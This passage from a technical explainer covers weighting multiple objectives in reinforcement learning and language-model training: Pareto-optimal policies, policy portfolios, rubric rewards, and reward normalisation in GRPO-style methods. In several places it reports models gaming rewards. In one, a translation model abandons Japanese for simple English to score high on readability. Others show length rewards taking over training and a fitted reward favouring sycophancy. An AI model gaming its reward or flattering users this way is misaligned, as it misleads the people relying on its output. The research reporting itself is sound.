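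In one run, Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm finds every corner that is best under some set of weights. Ordinary value iteration calculates the best total an agent can get from each situation by adding the immediate reward to the discounted best total from the next situation, repeating this until the totals settle. Their version stores a set of points for each situation instead of one number, and at each step it removes the points that would not be best under any weights. The agent can then switch to new weights without further learning. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of factors, and Barrett and Narayanan expected it to be manageable for about five or fewer.

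A weighted sum's inability to select policies inside the hull matters less if the agent can randomise. A guinea pig that goes to location 3 three times out of four and to location 1 otherwise gets 0.7 hay and 0.45 carrot on average, which beats location 4. A coin flip between the earlier options X (1, 0) and Y (0, 1) averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats Z (0.4, 0.4). For any option in a dent, some mixture of other options does at least as well on every factor. Someone who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by using a weighted sum, but someone who would still choose Z over the coin flip needs a non-linear objective.

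Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, proved that an agent can get this benefit by randomising its action in each state by a fixed rule, without picking between whole policies at random. Their result covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, no end point and a discount factor below 1. In such tasks, the set of totals that these policies can reach is convex (it has no dents), so every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some non-negative weights. Earlier researchers had believed that the set was irregular and that weighted sums missed part of it.

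Being best for some weights doesn't mean that a designer can get the policy by setting those weights. Lu and his co-authors give an example with two states and two factors. In the first state, the agent chooses between rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1), and in the second between (10, 1) and (5, 2). After either choice it has an even chance of being in each state next, and the discount factor is 0.5. Four policies never randomise, and their totals from the first state are:

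| Choice in first state | Choice in second state | Totals | Best when the first factor's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) | below 0.17 |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) | between 0.17 and 0.5 |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) | above 0.5 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) | never |

An owner might prefer totals of (9.5, 5), which the agent can get by flipping a fair coin in the first state and always choosing (10, 1) in the second. This policy is Pareto-optimal, but it is best only when the two weights are equal, and then it ties with the second and third policies in the table and every mixture of them, all with a weighted total of 7.25. The owner therefore can't specify it with weights alone. It would be easy to run, since it randomises in only one state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, in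 a closely related kind of task, randomising in at most one state is enough to reach any point between two neighbouring corners.

Lu and his co-authors solve this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, equal to a constant α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. In the example, the chance of choosing (1, 5) in the first state becomes a logistic function of 4(w2 − w1)/α, the same form as the model of human choices. If α is 1, the chance falls gradually from 60% to 50% to 40% as the first factor's weight rises from 0.45 to 0.50 to 0.55. If α is 0.1, it falls from 98% to 50% to 2%, which is almost a jump. The bonus also makes the agent sometimes take an action that is worse by its owner's weights. On four simulated robots, agents with the bonus did better than earlier methods across randomly chosen weights, but in a test on one of the robots the largest bonus reduced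 performance.

### One agent for many weightings

If an agent's network takes the weights as an input, along with the agent's situation, the agent can adapt to new weights without the delay of retraining. Abels, Roijers and their co-authors built such a network for a mining cart that had to adapt to changes in the value of two ores and the cost of fuel. To keep it from forgetting how to act under old weights, they trained it on each experience twice, once with the current weights and once with a randomly chosen earlier set.

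Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, made such a network reuse what it learns for one weight vector when it learns for another. When their program updates its estimates for one weight vector, it also considers the totals it has estimated for others, and uses whichever are best under the current weights. A delivery agent that found a route while practising for a hurried owner could then use it for a cautious one. In one of their four test tasks, a branching path led to fruits with different amounts of six nutrients, and each fruit was the best choice for some weights. With 64 fruits, the new method scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding the right set of fruits, compared with 0.914 for a similar method without this reuse, and both did worse with 128 fruits.

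Developers of language models can write the weights into the prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a model on instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and rewarded each response by the sum of its scores on the two factors, weighted by those percentages. Choosing which weights to train on is difficult because the best choice depends on the factors. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it made the model lose most of its range, and lopsided weights worked better.

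Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights under which the model currently earns the least reward. It gave the best set of trade-offs on most of their tasks and took 8.95 hours of processor time, about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each weighting. But a low reward doesn't always mean there is much to improve. A delivery agent that always took the best route would have its lowest total, 0.60, at weights of about (0.48, 0.39, 0.13), where all three routes tie. A method that favours low totals would keep training the agent at those weights, although the agent had nothing left to learn.

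Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, apply the weights to the model's parameters instead. For each objective, they train an *adapter*, a small set of changes to a fixed model's parameters. With weights λ1 and λ2, the model uses its original parameters plus λ1 times the first adapter and λ2 times the second, up to a constant. During training, the same weights combine the rewards, so each adapter learns from responses that the combined model produced.

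They tested Qwen3.5-9B at eleven settings, moving the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness in steps of 0.1. They also counted *reversals*, steps at which an objective gained weight but its average score fell.

| Method | Range of helpfulness scores | Range of harmlessness scores | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed adapters | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.300 | 0.379 | 5 |

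By the proof above, a model that was optimal at every setting would have no reversals. A few could still appear by chance, since each average used one response per prompt. The training also rescales each reward within small groups of responses, so it doesn't maximise a fixed weighted sum. The difference in range is too large for these explanations, which suggests that the prompted model mostly ignored its weights. The comparison didn't include MAESTRO, so better practice might narrow the gap.

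One model for all weightings can do at least as well as a model trained for a single one. With equal weights, the mixed adapters scored 5.586 on helpfulness and 8.487 on harmlessness, while the better of two models trained only for equal weights scored 5.040 and 7.747. The specialised model can't have been the best possible for its weights, since the mixed adapters scored higher on both measures.

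### A small set of policies

A developer can also keep a few fixed policies and give each user the most suitable one. This works because a policy that is best for one weight vector is nearly best for similar ones. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use the term *portfolio* for a set of policies such that, for every weight vector w, at least one policy π in the set satisfies

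total of π under w ≥ (1 − ε) × (best possible total under w) − δ

The tolerances ε and δ set how much a user may lose compared with having a policy of their own.

Their algorithm, PALM, starts with a grid of weight vectors fine enough that every possible vector is close to one on the grid. Training a model for each would take too much computation, so PALM skips some vectors. It can do this because the best possible total halfway between two weight vectors is never more than the average of the best totals at those two vectors. In the delivery example with a quiet weight of 0.1, the best totals are 0.74 at a speed weight of 0.3 and 0.69 at 0.6. No route, even one the designer hasn't discovered, can therefore total more than 0.715 at 0.45. Route B totals 0.635 there, which is within 11.2% of that limit, so a designer who accepts a loss of 12% doesn't need to look for a better route at 0.45.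 Once the trained models cover the whole grid, PALM removes any that the others make unnecessary.

Kim and colleagues prove that a portfolio for d rewards needs at most d·(2 + (6/μ)·ln(1/α))^(d−1) policies, where μ and α are smaller for stricter tolerances. This limit is very loose. For three rewards, with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it is about 232,000 policies, even though ε can then be as large as 0.2.

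Far fewer models were enough in practice. In one experiment, PALM fine-tuned a small language model on four rewards, including coherence and safety. The grid had 14,911 weight vectors, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 models and kept five. The table shows the largest loss across 50 test weightings, compared with a model trained for each weighting.

| Policies kept | PALM | Evenly spaced weights | Random weights |
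|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.6% | 49.0% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 38.4% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 15.9% | 43.4% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |

PALM had an advantage here because it could choose among 9 to 13 trained models, while the other methods trained only as many as they kept. This explains only part of the difference, since the same search on an evenly spaced grid, with about as many training runs, generally still gave worse results than PALM. The researchers' theorem doesn't guarantee the measured percentages, because they tuned the search without enforcing all the conditions the theorem requires.

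A portfolio can also help people who don't know what weights they want. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still be surprised by how a model with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 behaves. Comparing a few models is easier than choosing weights, if the models behave differently. In one example, the researchers asked models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The models with weights of (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) gave nearly identical answers, both saying it was not wrong. The model with weights of about (0.70, 0.30), which PALM had chosen, answered that people generally consider it wrong.

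### When exact weights matter

An error in the weights has no effect if the agent's policy stays the same. If the policy changes, the owner's loss depends on how far the weights are from the boundary. Let w be the owner's true weights and w′ the ones the agent uses, with best policies π and π′. Since π′ does at least as well as π under w′, the owner loses at most

(w − w′)·(μ(π) − μ(π′))

Suppose the owner's true weights are (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) but the agent uses (0.48, 0.42, 0.10) and takes route B instead of A. The formula limits the loss to 0.03. The actual loss is 0.01, because the owner values A at 0.61 and B at 0.60. If the true weights were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), taking B instead of A would result in a loss of 0.31.

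A small error near a boundary therefore changes the agent's behaviour a lot but leaves the owner only slightly worse off, though it may harm the pedestrians along route A more.

There is a well-known argument that exact weights rarely matter. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in 1979 that sums with equal weights predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than expert judges did, and about as well as weights fitted to data. This works when the factors tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and school marks do. If n factors vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the correlation between an equal-weight total and a total with weights w that add up to 1 is

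√( (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / (n·((1 − ρ)·‖w‖² + ρ)) )

For weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this gives:

| Correlation between factors | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.79 |
| −0.3 | 0.58 |
| −0.45 | 0.32 |

An agent usually faces the lower half of this table, because it has to choose among Pareto-optimal options, which trade one factor off against another. With two factors, ranking these options by one exactly reverses the ranking by the other. With more factors, some pairs can still agree. Among the three delivery routes, the correlation is 0.19 between safety and quiet but −0.97 between speed and safety. Equal weights are therefore much riskier for choosing a route than for predicting grades.

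Exact weights can still matter little in a particular case. In the kidney exchange, replacing the values assigned to patients with very different ones that kept the same ranking hardly changed who got a transplant. A designer can check how much the exact weights matter by changing one at a time until the agent's choice changes. The delivery agent's owner gave swing weights of (0.56, 0.33, 0.11), which lead to route A.

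| Change to one weight | New choice |
|---|---|
| Speed falls below 0.41 | C |
| Safety rises above 0.46 | B |
| Quiet rises above 0.21 | C |

In the anchoring experiment with apartments, the average weights differed by at most 0.06 between the two ways of asking. An error of that size in any one weight would not change this agent's route. This owner's swing weights and direct importance ratings differ by more than 0.06, so measuring the swing weights more precisely would not close the gap.

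## Weights in the training of language models

A program can't directly measure whether an explanation is clear or medical advice is cautious enough. Developers who want to train a language model on such qualities often write a *rubric*, a list of separately graded criteria, and have another language model grade each output against it.

### From a rubric to a reward

The grader gives an output a score on each criterion, often 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted sum of these scores is the reward. The developer can use reinforcement learning to make high-reward outputs more likely, or pick the outputs with the highest rewards and train the model to imitate them.

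With yes-or-no scores, the range behind a weight is clear, because the weight is always the value of a criterion going from unmet to met. Equal weights can still produce badly misleading scores. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. If the criteria are a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing, a wrong answer that meets the other two scores 2/3, while a plain "Paris" scores 1/3. In another of the paper's examples, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation, so a response that makes it gets credit three times. This is the splitting problem from the questionnaires, where dividing safety into collisions and theft gave it more total weight.

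### Where rubric weights come from

Many developers set the weights by hand. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) uses official weights of 3 for each hard criterion and 1 for each soft one, so meeting four soft criteria counts for more than meeting a single hard criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) sorts criteria into four classes, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and gives each class a higher starting weight than the one before.

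Developers can also fit the weights to preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare pairs of research reports, with at least three experts per pair. They trained a model to write criteria and weights for any new research question. Part of its reward was +1 if the weighted average of the graded scores put the experts' preferred report first, and −1 if it didn't. The resulting rubrics identified the preferred reports better than generic rubrics or rubrics from a model without this training. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) starts with weights from a teacher model, which can give too much weight to secondary behaviour. It keeps the criteria fixed and searches for the weights that rank coding agents' past attempts most nearly in order of their outcomes.

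The easiest option is to ask a language model for the weights, but this often adds little. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, trained three models with equal weights and with weights from GPT-4o. Average scores across six benchmarks were 43.5 with equal weights and 43.3 with GPT-4o's for the smallest model, 58.0 and 58.6 for the next, and 65.5 and 66.4 for the largest. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, compared weights that a judge model wrote for each task with one fixed set of hand-chosen weights. The fixed set scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety and about the same on usefulness. One possible reason is that good responses tend to meet many criteria at once, so exact weights matter less, as in Dawes's predictions of students' grades.

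### Judging importance two criteria at a time

Yang and colleagues thought a model might judge importance more reliably if it compared only two criteria at a time. They asked a language model which of two criteria mattered more for a given prompt, then repeated the question with the order reversed. If both answers picked the same criterion, they set the ratio of its importance to the other's to a fixed value α. Otherwise, they set the ratio to 1. The weights were the principal eigenvector of the matrix of ratios, as in Saaty's analytic hierarchy process.

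Suppose the model ranks the correct answer as more important than the heading and the closing, which it ranks equally. With α = 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so "Paris" scores 0.6 and the wrong answer scores 0.4. With α = 2 the two responses tie, and with five decorative criteria instead of two, α would have to be above 5 for "Paris" to win. The model only ranks the criteria, so whoever sets α decides how much more important one is than another.

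If the answers contradict each other too much, the model compares every pair of criteria again after seeing its earlier answers and reasons. Comparing ten criteria takes 90 questions per round, but all responses to the same prompt share the weights.

The researchers tested the method on six sets of response pairs with known preferences. All the weighting methods used the same criteria and grades. The table shows how often each method's weighted sum picked the preferred response.

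| Test set | Equal weights | Weights asked for directly | Best of six other methods | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0% | 72.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |

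The largest gain over equal weights is 4.2 percentage points, or 5.79% in relative terms. The lead over the best other method is between 0.2 and 1.3 points. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because the researchers chose α and the threshold for contradictions separately for each test set. The advantage seems to depend on asking the model about one pair at a time. When it compared all the pairs in a single answer, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 75.8%, lower than with equal weights.

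Yang and colleagues then used the weighted scores as rewards to train three small models. They measured how often a judge preferred each model's responses to a reference model's, correcting for length.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Average of repeated direct weights | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 37.7% |
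| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% |

Better weights more than doubled the gain from training in each case. Most of that improvement can also be achieved with less effort by prompting a model for weights several times and averaging the results.

### A constitution as 329 criteria

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a weight changes a trained model's behaviour in the intended way. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, into 329 criteria. About 60% of these concern avoiding harm and being helpful. Each criterion measures one behaviour in one direction. For example, there are separate criteria for feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft, and for how fully a response argues the liberal side and the conservative side.

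Some criteria can't be graded from the response alone. Praise for a poem may be sincere, so the grader for *sycophancy* (shifting an answer towards what the user wants to hear) has the model answer the same request again without the user's opinion. The score depends on how much closer the original response is to that opinion than the new one.

Many of the 329 criteria rarely applied to the experiments, so the researchers used only the 89 whose scores varied enough to be informative or that they planned to reweight. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each graded a set of candidate responses on these criteria, then read the constitution and ranked the same candidates. The researchers fitted the weights with a version of the logistic choice model that treats a ranking as a series of choices. The top response is chosen from all the candidates, the next from those that remain, and so on.

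To steer a model, they left most of the fitted weights alone and changed a few:

new reward = fitted reward + (β_lean/2)·σ_pol·(conservative − liberal) + β_help·σ_harm·(sum of four helpfulness scores)

Here σ_pol and σ_harm are the standard deviations of the fitted reward over the candidates for political questions and for harmful requests, respectively. If a response's score rises by one point on conservative argument and falls by one on liberal argument, its reward rises by β_lean standard deviations. The researchers tried values of β_lean from −3 to 3 and of β_help from 0 to 1, as well as infinite values. An infinite value gives the chosen criteria strict priority, so the rest of the reward only breaks ties, which are common because the grades are whole numbers.

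For each of 1,000 political questions and 1,000 harmful requests, the program selected the candidate with the highest reward. The candidates were deliberately varied, and those for a harmful request, for example, included two existing answers, a milder rewrite and a refusal. For each setting of the weights, the researchers separately fine-tuned the original model to imitate the selected responses, along with 500 general examples. A different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judged the trained models' answers to new prompts.

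Raising β_lean moved all three models from liberal towards conservative answers, including on seven groups of topics left out of training, such as abortion and guns. Their answers covered a range similar to that of existing models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range. Raising β_help made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harm left out of training. This trade-off was partly built in, because the researchers had chosen requests for which the more helpful of two existing answers was less safe. The judge also rated full help with a harmful request as highly helpful, so the result doesn't show that a model must become more dangerous to be more useful for ordinary requests.

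Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but rewarding helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially versions of Gemma with strong conservative weights. Scores on a test of general knowledge stayed roughly stable. On a test of following instructions, Gemma mostly scored higher after fine-tuning, while Qwen and GPT-OSS scored lower. These changes occurred across the different weight settings, so the fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause than any particular weight.

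The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on it was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, even though all three models were given the same document. Gemma's positive weight doesn't prove that it prefers flattery as such, because with 89 overlapping criteria, one weight can absorb the effect of another. But a developer who trained on Gemma's fitted reward would have been rewarding sycophancy, and the list of weights made this visible.

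The researchers corrected this by penalising both sycophancy and its opposite, contradicting users to seem independent. They then had the models rate identical texts after users said they liked or disliked them. Stronger penalties greatly narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the effect carried over to arguments. Some gap remained even at the strongest penalty, partly because of grading errors. Requiring weights of zero or more for desirable criteria and zero or less for undesirable ones gave similar results, and developers can do this without inspecting every weight.

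The choice of criteria also limits which preferences the weights can encode. Gaebler and colleagues corrupted the rankings of job recommendations so that they increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them, but the rubric rewards mostly didn't. The rubric measured how much a person's gender changed the recommendation but not which gender benefited, so no weight on that criterion could favour stereotypes.

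### Why written weights differ from effective ones

Gaebler and colleagues scaled their changes to how much the reward varied. Without such a correction, the written weights can differ from how much each reward counts in practice. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format. If the two rewards are added with equal weights, going from the lowest to the highest correctness reward changes the total six times as much as getting the format right.

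Stretching every reward to the same range may not be enough, because the effect of a reward in training depends on how much it actually varies between responses. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived this for a common method that trains on the summed reward. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the training signal is

(standard deviation of that reward) / (standard deviation of the total)

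If two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. Their correlations with the total are therefore 0.20 and 0.98, and the less variable reward has almost no effect on training.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into Japanese using the sum of two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. The untrained model's average scores were similar, at 0.65 and 0.67, but readability can vary more between outputs, as it did in the training run they plotted for another model. Llama eventually stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge preferred its outputs to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation before adding them, this rose to 68.8%.

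The developer has to decide when to measure each reward's variation. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no rubric scores with continuous scores from a reward model. It measures each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before reinforcement learning starts, and keeps them fixed. This holds the trade-off rates constant during training, but the initial values may no longer describe the rewards for responses the model produces later.

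### Normalising the sum or its parts

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the method that Ichihara and colleagues analysed, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them. If response j has a total reward of R_j, its *advantage* is

A_j = (R_j − average of the totals) / (standard deviation of the totals)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

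If the totals of two responses differ by d, each total is d/2 from the average and the standard deviation is d/√2. The advantages are then ±1/√2, or about ±0.71, whatever d is. If each response gets two rewards of 0 or 1, a pair with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair with totals of 0 and 2, although in the second pair one response is better on both rewards.

Weights can cancel in the same way. If two responses are equally correct but differ in length, their totals differ by the weight on length. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that weight, so a length weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a length weight of 1. This happens in a group of any size when only one reward varies.

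Liu and colleagues' method, *Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization* (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before weighting and adding:

A_j = w1·(r1_j − average of r1)/(standard deviation of r1) + w2·(r2_j − average of r2)/(standard deviation of r2) + ...

It then rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts to keep their size stable. Ichihara and colleagues had already normalised each reward separately, but without this final rescaling.

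*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the denominator of GRPO. The variance of the total reward is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of rewards, including each reward paired with itself. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale, and divides by the square root of their sum. In the paper's example of four responses with three rewards, the variance of the largest reward makes up 91% of the sum under GRPO. Under CorrGRPO, each reward paired with itself contributes exactly 1.

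The table compares the methods for two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1. It shows GDPO before the rescaling across the batch.

| How the better response differs | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on one reward, weight 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 |
| Better on both rewards, weights 1 | ±0.71 | ±1.41 | ±0.50 |
| Better only on length, weight 0.25 | ±0.71 | ±0.18 | ±0.13 |

Both newer methods preserve the small weight on length in the last row, but only GDPO gives a stronger signal when a response is better on both rewards. CorrGRPO also leaves the numerator unchanged, so within a group it multiplies every response's advantage by the same number. This changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, but a reward from −3 to 3 still dominates a reward from 0 to 1 when the method compares two responses to the same prompt.

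GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, so the effective weight on the raw reward is w divided by that standard deviation, which differs between prompts and changes as the model learns. GDPO can also fail to separate different combinations of rewards. Suppose two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so every advantage is zero, as it is under GRPO, although Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages. In CorrGRPO, the correlations add up to zero when two rewards are perfectly opposed within a group. If the weights are also unequal, only a small constant in the denominator keeps the advantages from becoming infinite.

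GDPO did better than GRPO in the tool-calling experiment. For the smaller of two models, over five training runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of responses in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A model trained with GRPO but without the division by the standard deviation never produced the correct format, even though removing the division gives totals of 0 and 2 a larger advantage than totals of 0 and 1. A possible reason is that the division magnifies differences in format when the responses to a prompt are equally correct, and without it these differences stay small compared with differences in correctness on other prompts.

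Hu and colleagues compared all three methods on writing code, with seven rewards whose weights ranged from 0.05 for correct syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. Averaged over four benchmarks, the largest model solved 47.3% of problems with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average for the three smaller models. The researchers didn't vary the weights, so the results show that CorrGRPO produced models that solved more problems, but not that those models followed the priorities set by the weights more closely.

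### A test of unequal weights

Liu and colleagues varied the weights in a mathematics experiment. A response earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). The length reward was much easier to earn. In the training run they describe in most detail, models trained with GRPO and GDPO both earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness initially fell.

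The researchers then trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a weight of 1 on correctness and smaller weights on length. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of responses that were too long on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The share moved by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. The researchers' explanation is that the length reward is easier to earn than the correctness reward, so a model will pursue length unless its weight is small enough to compensate.

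The normalisation may also contribute. Consider an invented group of 16 responses, of which eight are correct and one of those eight is too long. Under GDPO, a correct answer contributes about +0.97 to a response's advantage, while being the only long response contributes −3.75 times the length weight. The long response's advantage is then:

| Length weight | Advantage of the correct but long response |
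|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.78 |
| 0.75 | −1.84 |
| 0.5 | −0.91 |
| 0.25 | +0.03 |

At all three higher weights, training makes this correct answer less likely. The penalty is large because almost every other response is short, so the standard deviation of the length reward is small. Under GRPO, the advantage in this example turns positive at a higher weight, about 0.53.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) also concludes that weights have limited effect under GRPO, because they change when a secondary reward starts to take over training but not the final outcome. The highest weight that would prevent a takeover varies between prompts and is zero for some, so no single positive weight prevents a takeover on every prompt.

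### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward itself. Under a *conditioned* reward, a response earns the length reward only if its answer is correct. With a weight of 1 on correctness and w on length, the totals are:

| Response | Length always rewarded | Length rewarded only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
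| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

If brevity is always rewarded and w is 1, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. If brevity is rewarded only when the answer is correct, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one for any positive w, so correctness takes strict priority. The weight then determines only how much more a short correct answer earns than a long correct one. As with the joint term for the hard-drive buyer, the value of one factor depends on another.

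On the AIME problems, the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B were:

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the conditioned reward was more accurate than the untrained model, and it also cut overlong responses from 85.6% to 12.3%. Part of the gain over the ordinary length reward probably comes from letting the model write longer responses to hard problems, where it often fails to earn the length reward anyway. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-percentage-point gain from conditioning GDPO's reward equals one or two problems, although accuracy was averaged over 16 attempts at each. On the other four benchmarks, conditioning changed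 GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

Weights also became more useful. As the weight on the conditioned length reward fell from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses rose steadily under both methods.

Conditioning requires a developer to know which reward should come first. Another approach automatically moves weight towards criteria the model still fails. Huang and colleagues multiply each base weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P is how fully the model's better responses already satisfy the criterion. Their best version scored between 1.4 and 2.5 points higher on average than the best fixed weights. But the adjustment can override the developer's priorities. If safety is 90% satisfied and humour is 50% satisfied, humour's weight grows by a factor of 25 relative to safety's. *MetaRubric* also shifts weight towards failed criteria, but limits the changes to preserve the rubric's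 original priorities.

### Why reweighting worked in one study and not in the other

Gaebler and colleagues changed a few weights and got the behaviour they wanted, while Liu and colleagues halved a weight and saw almost no effect. The difference may be due to how each study converted rewards into a training signal.

Gaebler and colleagues selected responses from a fixed set of candidates, so a program could find the best one exactly. The proof that raising a factor's weight never lowers an optimal agent's total on that factor therefore applies to the selected responses. For example, raising the weight on conservative argument can't lower the grader's total score for conservative argument in the training data. The candidates also included deliberately different answers, so changing a weight could usually change the selection, leaving fine-tuning as the only step that could go wrong.

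In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it produces itself, so once nearly all of them are short, few long ones are left for a lower length weight to favour. Normalisation changes the effective weights at the same time, and training isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for them. Strong optimisation can also increase behaviour that no criterion scores. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their weights under reinforcement learning.

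The studies also differed in the difficulty of what they rewarded and the size of their changes. A conservative argument is probably about as easy to write as a liberal one, whereas a correct answer to a competition problem is much harder to produce than a short one. Gaebler and colleagues made large changes, up to three standard deviations of the whole reward, while Liu and colleagues reduced one weight by at most three quarters.

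Weights can remain reliable under reinforcement learning. Karouzos and Aletras used it to train their mixed adapters, which followed changes in the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness with only one reversal. To test why halving the length weight had little effect in Liu and colleagues' work, researchers could use the same correctness and length rewards to select from a fixed set of answers. If halving the weight then produced noticeably longer responses, reinforcement learning and its normalisation would be the cause. If it still had little effect, the weights were probably too far from the point at which the preferred answers change.

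## Wrong, missing and uncertain weights

A designer who dislikes an agent's behaviour can change its weights, but this helps only if the weights are wrong. The objective may also omit a factor, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, or measure a factor in a way that doesn't track what the owner cares about.

### What each fault costs

Let w be the owner's true weights, x* the best option under those weights, and x′ the option the agent chose. Then

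loss = w·s(x*) − w·s(x′)

Both terms use the true weights and true scores, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero if the faulty objective still leads to the best option.

Suppose the delivery agent's owner has true weights of 0.40 on speed, 0.50 on safety and 0.10 on quiet. Route B scores highest at 0.67, followed by C at 0.58 and A at 0.53. Any of three faults can make the agent choose route A, a loss of 0.14 compared with B.

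| Fault | What the agent uses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights somewhat off | Weights (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Safety left out | Weights (0.40, 0, 0.10) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Poor measure of safety | Correct weights, but A's safety recorded as 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

In the last row, the agent judges safety by reported accidents, and hardly anyone reports accidents on route A. Raising the safety weight would not help, because A and B have the same recorded safety score.

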